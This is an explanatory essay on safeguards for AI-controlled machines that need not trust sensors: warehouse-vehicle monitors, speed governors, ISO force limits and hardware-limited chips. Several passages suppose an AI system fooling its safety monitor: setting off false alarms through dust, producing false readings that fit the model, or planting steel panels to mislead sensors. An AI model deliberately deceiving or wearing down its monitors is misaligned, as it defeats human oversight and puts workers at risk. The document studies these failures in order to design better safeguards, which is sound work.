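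The stall protections on flight 888T were in effect a fallback controller, and they failed because they relied on the frozen sensors. An aircraft's fallback should at least use different sensors from those whose failure it has to handle. For example, a fallback for failed angle-of-attack sensors could use speed and engine power instead.

Grids resemble aircraft in this respect, because disconnecting a power station on a false alarm can itself cause harm. Liu and colleagues mention the blackout of August 2003, which affected an area of North America with about 50 million people. A controller that shuts down whenever its readings look strange would be a poor safeguard for a grid.

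### False alarms and forced shutdowns

Even where stopping is safe, someone has to choose the monitor's threshold. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the monitor makes ten independent checks a second.

| Threshold | False alarms from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 15 cm | About 97 an hour |
| 20 cm | About 2 an hour |
| 25 cm | About one in 48 hours |

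A warehouse manager would want an alarm threshold of 25 cm. But if the monitor bases each prediction on the latest reading, a rangefinder frozen at 6.0 m produces a residual of only 20 cm at every check, so the alarm never sounds. Comparing readings half a second apart solves this, because the residual grows to 1.0 m. A slower error could still go undetected. If the rangefinder overstates the distance by an extra 1 cm with each reading, it is wrong by a metre after ten seconds, but the half-second residual is only 5 cm. Liu and colleagues analyse a similar extension of their attack, which exploits the small errors that a monitor has to tolerate.

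Unnecessary braking can be dangerous on a road. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024). Bloomfield and Rushby raise the same objection to simple emergency brakes and propose an intermediate layer. Suppose a car's main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would slam on the brakes at the last moment. An intermediate system with a different, simpler model could notice the possible hazard earlier and change lanes. It would only have to reduce how often the emergency brake is needed, not guarantee safety.

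An AI system could also set off the monitor on purpose, for instance by driving through dust. With a black-box simplex design, each forced stop would still be safe if the state estimate and the model were right, so the immediate loss would be working time. The greater danger is that a manager tired of needless stops raises the threshold or tells staff to restart the vehicle without inspecting it.

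A stricter rule would keep the vehicle out of service after an alarm until someone finds the cause, and would require approval from outside the warehouse to change the threshold. Developers might also penalise the AI system for every alarm. That would remove any reason to cause false alarms, but it would reward the system for keeping the residual small, which it could do by driving predictably or by producing false readings that fit the model.

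## What can be guaranteed without trusting the sensors?

Some guarantees hold whatever the sensors report. For example, a false reading can mislead the gate, the monitor and the fallback controller, but it cannot make a vehicle go faster than its drivetrain allows. Such guarantees are much weaker than "the vehicle never hits anybody" and require much lower speeds, but an AI system cannot undermine them by leaving steel panels in the aisle.

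### Guarantees for every possible reading

The certificates discussed so far guarantee that the vehicle stops in time if the reading is accurate to within e. A guarantee over all readings is that some harmful quantity stays below a limit for every reading y and every command u. The proof doesn't depend on the value of y, so the guarantee holds even if y is inaccurate.

A gate alone cannot provide a useful guarantee without trusting the sensors, because it would have to stop the vehicle from ever moving. Such a guarantee requires changing the machine so that even the worst state is tolerable. For example, a vehicle that can only move very slowly does limited damage at full power, even with a person standing at its bumper.

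Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to mix levels of world model. They suggest Level 5 for sensors and a weaker level for social phenomena. At Level 5, the specification holds in all possible worlds. At Level 4, the model is formally verified to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.

Level 5 would be empty if taken literally. It is more useful to read it as requiring the proof to hold for everything the sensors could report, while allowing it to rely on a model of the rest of the machine. The creeping vehicle would then be at Level 5 for its rangefinder and at best Level 4 for its drivetrain.

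### A vehicle that can only creep

Suppose the vehicle weighs 100 kg with its load, and the warehouse fits a mechanical governor, in which spinning weights swing outwards and apply a brake. With the governor set to 0.3 m/s, the vehicle's kinetic energy is at most

½ × 100 × 0.3² = 4.5 J,

whatever the scanner reports and whatever the AI system commands. That is the energy the vehicle would gain by falling about 5 mm. At 2 m/s it would have 200 J.

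A governor is a sensor in a loose sense because it responds to speed, but it produces no data for software to misread, and nothing in the aisle affects it.

The 4.5 J figure still depends on physical assumptions, and the AI system can affect some of them by choosing loads and routes. With another 400 kg on board, the vehicle would have 22.5 J of kinetic energy at the same speed. If it drove off a loading dock 1 m high, it would land with about 980 J. The warehouse therefore needs a lift too weak to raise a heavier load, and a kerb along the dock.

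The cap also limits only the energy the vehicle carries, not the energy it can release. A gentle nudge could tip a 20 kg box off a shelf 2 m up, and the box would reach the floor with about 390 J.

### Is 4.5 joules safe?

According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), safety measures for industrial robots must either prevent collisions or keep their force and pressure below set limits. Preventing collisions usually requires perception, but limiting their force does not.

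The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the limits in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Many of them come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that the 2025 revision of the main robot standard, ISO 10218-2, adopts these limits unchanged. The revision uses the word "collaborative" only for a particular use of a robot, no longer for the robot itself.

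The specification treats each part of the body as a spring with stiffness k. If F is the largest permitted force, the spring may absorb at most F²/(2k) of energy (*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, 2023). For most parts of the body, the permitted force is twice as high in a brief impact as in sustained contact. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a sustained force limit of 130 N and a stiffness of 60 N/mm for the lower leg. A brief impact there may therefore reach 260 N, which gives an energy limit of 260²/(2 × 60,000) ≈ 0.56 J.

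Not all of the vehicle's 4.5 J goes into the leg if the person is free to move, because some of it remains as motion after the impact. For a vehicle of mass M and a body part of effective mass m, the energy absorbed is

½ × (mM/(m + M)) × v².

The specification sets m at 75 kg for a standing person's leg, because a leg bearing someone's weight can't swing away. At 0.3 m/s, the vehicle then transfers about 1.9 J to the leg. The table applies the same calculation to other parts of the body.

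| Part of the body | Absorbed from the vehicle if free to move | Limit for a brief impact | Limit if clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.19 J | 0.03 J | 0.03 J |
| Hand or fingers | 0.03 J | 0.52 J | 0.13 J |
| Chest | 1.29 J | 1.57 J | 0.39 J |
| Thigh or knee | 1.93 J | 1.94 J | 0.48 J |
| Lower leg | 1.93 J | 0.56 J | 0.14 J |

The creeping vehicle stays within the force limits for a hand or a chest, barely meets the limit for a thigh, and exceeds the limit for the lower leg, which a low vehicle is most likely to hit. The peak force on the leg would be about 480 N, and the limit is 260 N. Since the limits mark the onset of pain, this probably means a bruise rather than a fracture. A rubber bumper that compresses by 1 mm for every 10 N would reduce the peak to about 180 N, again without any sensor. Without the bumper, the vehicle would also exceed the 65 N limit for the face of somebody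 lying on the floor. The bumper would reduce the peak force on the face to about 58 N, but only if the head is free to move.

### Why an energy cap does not exclude crushing

If the leg is trapped between the vehicle and a rack, it can't move away and can absorb all 4.5 J. On the spring model, the force then reaches about 735 N, against a limit of 130 N. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for this case but leaves the formula for the masses unchanged, which may underestimate the risk. They recommend keeping the machine's whole kinetic energy below the limit for a clamped body part. For a hand or a lower leg, the vehicle would have to slow to about 5 cm/s, and would take nearly 17 minutes to travel a 50 m aisle.

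Even that would not rule out crushing, because once the vehicle has pinned the leg and stopped, its kinetic energy is zero but its motor can keep pushing. If the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the floor is 0.5, the wheels can push with up to about 490 N without slipping, and can continue until the battery runs out.

The missing safeguard is a limit on force. A clutch that slips at 100 N would keep the sustained push below the limits for a leg or a hand, but it would not limit the force of the initial impact. It would also prevent the vehicle from climbing a slope steeper than about one in ten.

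Injury also depends on pressure. Zanella and colleagues note that the same energy hurts far more when it comes from a needle than from a foam ball. A load with a sharp corner could injure someone at a speed and force that would be harmless with a flat bumper.

Another part of the 2025 revision, ISO 10218-1, combines such limits in a new category of robot, Class I. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes the conditions: the moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, the tool moves at no more than 250 mm/s, and the robot can push with no more than 50 N. The robot's physical capability must stay within these limits without help from any safety function, so they are in effect a guarantee over all sensor readings. At those limits the robot has about 0.31 J of kinetic energy, and 50 N is below the onset of pain at every point on the body that the Mainz study tested.

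Because these physical limits already reduce the danger, the standard allows less reliable safety electronics in a Class I robot. It requires only performance level b, on a scale from a to e, whereas other robots usually need level d. Ferraro and colleagues note that the standard doesn't clearly define clamping force, and that most mobile robots won't qualify for Class I because the base counts towards their weight. The warehouse vehicle exceeds both the weight and speed limits.

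The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks, also includes the 0.3 m/s figure. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) describes a case in which a truck may travel at up to that speed with its detection of people switched off, provided there is more than 500 mm of clearance on both sides and ahead, as well as floor markings or extra warnings. The clearance presumably gives people room to step aside, so the standard doesn't rely on low speed alone. But a truck has to close the gap ahead whenever it picks up a pallet, and a low speed doesn't prevent it from trapping someone there.

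The standard also does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. ISO has since published a second edition, *Industrial trucks* (2023), so a designer should take the figure from that edition.

### What perception buys

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much speed a robot loses under worst-case assumptions. A lightweight arm could touch a person's chest at about 1.5 m/s on average without exceeding the limits, if the person is free to move. If there is no way to determine which part of the body the arm might hit or to rule out clamping, the calculation has to assume a clamped face, and the permitted speed falls to about 0.10 m/s. Part of this loss comes from a cruder estimate of the arm's own mass, but most of it comes from not knowing where the person is.

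They would like future robots to adjust their limits to what they perceive. That would make robots far more productive, but safety would again depend on accurate perception, which the hardware limits had made unnecessary. An arm that mistakes a face for a chest would move at 1.5 m/s where the limit is about 0.2 m/s. Many factories already accept slower machines. Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* reports that driverless vehicles often keep to the speed limits meant for areas with people even when nobody is there.

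A software cap falls between the governor and the scanner. In an "energy tank", the control program tracks the energy it sends to the motors. It starts with a fixed allowance and can send no more energy once that is used up. Zanella and colleagues cite work in which a robot learning by trial and error stayed within such a limit.

This guarantee still depends on some readings being correct, because the program has to measure its own motors. But nothing in the aisle can distort the readings of a sensor inside a motor, and the designer can seal that sensor off from the AI system. The allowance must also be small, because with a large one the robot can be dangerous even though the mathematics of the method still works.

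### Which applications depend least on perception?

The proposers' examples differ greatly in how much they have to sense. A DNA synthesiser that checks each requested sequence against a list of forbidden ones depends least on perception, because requests arrive as data. A verifier could prove that, for every possible input, the screening program refuses any sequence on the list. A guarantee about the molecules produced also assumes that the machine makes the molecule in the file and that the hardware is as described, which, as Dickson argued, the owner cannot easily confirm.

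A short list of named pathogens is also much easier to specify than harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both versions, but the broader one needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. An application that needs no sensors can therefore still be among the hardest to get right.

Chips could also be designed to run only with permission. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a "crypto drip", a steady supply of digital tokens that a processor needs to keep running. If each token allows a fixed number of operations, the chip only has to check signatures and count operations. The remaining premises are that nobody can reset the counter, that the issuer's signing key stays secret, and, again, that the chip is as described.

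A time-limited chip also needs a clock, which is a sensor for time. Ordinary clock error hardly matters, because a quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by only about ten minutes a year. The danger is that someone could stop the clock or set it back, so that the chip's licence never runs out.

The designer could avoid relying on a clock by limiting the number of operations a chip performs instead of how long it runs. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could have a lifetime allowance of 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, enough for 30 days at full speed. Its owner could spread those operations over years but could not get more.

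A geofenced chip, which works only in certain places, needs an outside signal to determine its location. Tegmark and Omohundro propose giving it a secure GPS module, but a transmitter near the antenna can imitate the satellites' signals, and the module would then sign a false position.

A better premise is that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted station could send the chip a random number and time the signed answer. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so an answer within two milliseconds proves that whatever signed it is at most 300 km away. Delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, an error that is safe here but was dangerous for the rangefinder. This works as long as nobody has copied the signing key out of the chip.

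For all three chips, "the hardware is as described" is a strong assumption. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which a capacitor hidden in a chip charges whenever the chip runs a rare instruction, and eventually opens a backdoor. They want protected manufacturing and designs that make such flaws detectable. A governor is much easier to trust because a mechanic can take off the cover and look at the weights.

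A drone depends on perception far more, but only in flight. A lock that prevents takeoff without a signed permit uses only data. Once airborne, the drone needs sensors to determine where it is and what is below it. A governor helps little because gravity supplies the energy of a fall, and even a 250 g drone that fell 20 m would land with up to 49 J. A 30 m tether would keep the drone within 30 m of its anchor even if its GPS position was wrong, provided the line and anchor held, but a tethered drone cannot deliver parcels.

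Dalrymple and colleagues want the household robot to clean, fetch things, adapt to people with special needs, and ensure that no harm comes to anyone. If the hardware is as described, a light, weak arm would limit the harm from a collision, but there are other dangers. A kettle holding a litre of boiling water has only about 0.03 J of kinetic energy at 250 mm/s, yet it can scald someone badly. To avoid that, the robot has to recognise the kettle and the person. Its makers also couldn't simply follow the Class I rules in ISO 10218-1, because the standard doesn't cover consumer products or airborne robots (ISO, 2025).

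A critic could fairly object that the governor and the tether did not come from guaranteed-safe AI, since engineers fitted governors to steam engines in the eighteenth century. Formal proof contributes much more to the synthesiser and the chips, where the safeguard is a program and a verifier can cover every input. For a machine that moves among people, the guarantees that don't rely on sensors at all come mostly from ordinary mechanical engineering.

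### Four claims about the warehouse vehicle

The table below lists several exact claims the owner of the warehouse vehicle can make, each with its own premises. The first row is for the vehicle with the governor and a clutch that slips at 100 N. The other rows are for the vehicle without either, travelling at up to 2 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 2 m/s². In the third row, the gate acts on the shortest of three range readings, so it can tolerate two corrupted sensors (q = 2).

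| Claim | Premise | How to check it | What would break it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the sensors report, the vehicle has at most 4.5 J and its motor pushes with at most 100 N | The governor and clutch work, the loaded vehicle weighs at most 100 kg, and the floor is level | Weigh it, time it over 10 m at full power (at least 33 s), and let it push against a spring scale | Worn parts, a heavier load, a ramp | A 50 m aisle takes 167 s instead of 25 s |
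| It stops in time if the range error stays within 10 cm | The error limit holds for everything in the aisle | Compare readings with a tape measure for many materials and angles | Glass, an angled steel panel, a tipped bracket | At a reading of 2.0 m, it may drive at 1.93 m/s instead of 2.00 |
| It stops in time if at most two of three rangefinders are corrupted | The third rangefinder is accurate to within 10 cm | Study fault records, and list who or what can steer, update or service each one | One cause that affects all three, such as glass in front of three lasers | About three times as many needless stops |
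| It stops in time if the monitor raises the alarm while enough distance remains (2.0 m at full speed) | The alarm comes early enough and the fallback controller's brakes work | Freeze or skew a sensor on purpose and time the alarm | False readings that fit the model, slow drift, oil on the floor | About two false stops an hour with a 20 cm threshold |

The first claim is the only one that doesn't depend on what is in the aisle, and the only one an owner can check almost completely in an afternoon. But it doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will avoid anybody. The other three guarantee that it will avoid stationary obstacles, under premises that are much harder to check.

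The last three claims are also vulnerable to common-cause failure. A sheet of glass in front of three lasers makes all three premises false at once, because the monitor uses the same readings.

The governor would limit the damage on such a trip only if the vehicle was moving slowly at the time. One compromise is to limit the vehicle to 2 m/s in fenced aisles and 0.3 m/s everywhere else. A raised rail on the floor of each fenced aisle could release the governor mechanically, so the speed limit wouldn't depend on a scanner or map. If 40 m of a 50 m route is fenced, the trip takes about 53 s, compared with 167 s at 0.3 m/s throughout.

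This replaces trust in the rangefinder with trust that nobody is inside the fence. A lock can support that premise without any data if the vehicle can run only with the key that opens the aisle gate. The vehicle then cannot move while the gate is open, but the lock does not protect a worker who is still inside when a colleague closes the gate and returns the key to the vehicle.
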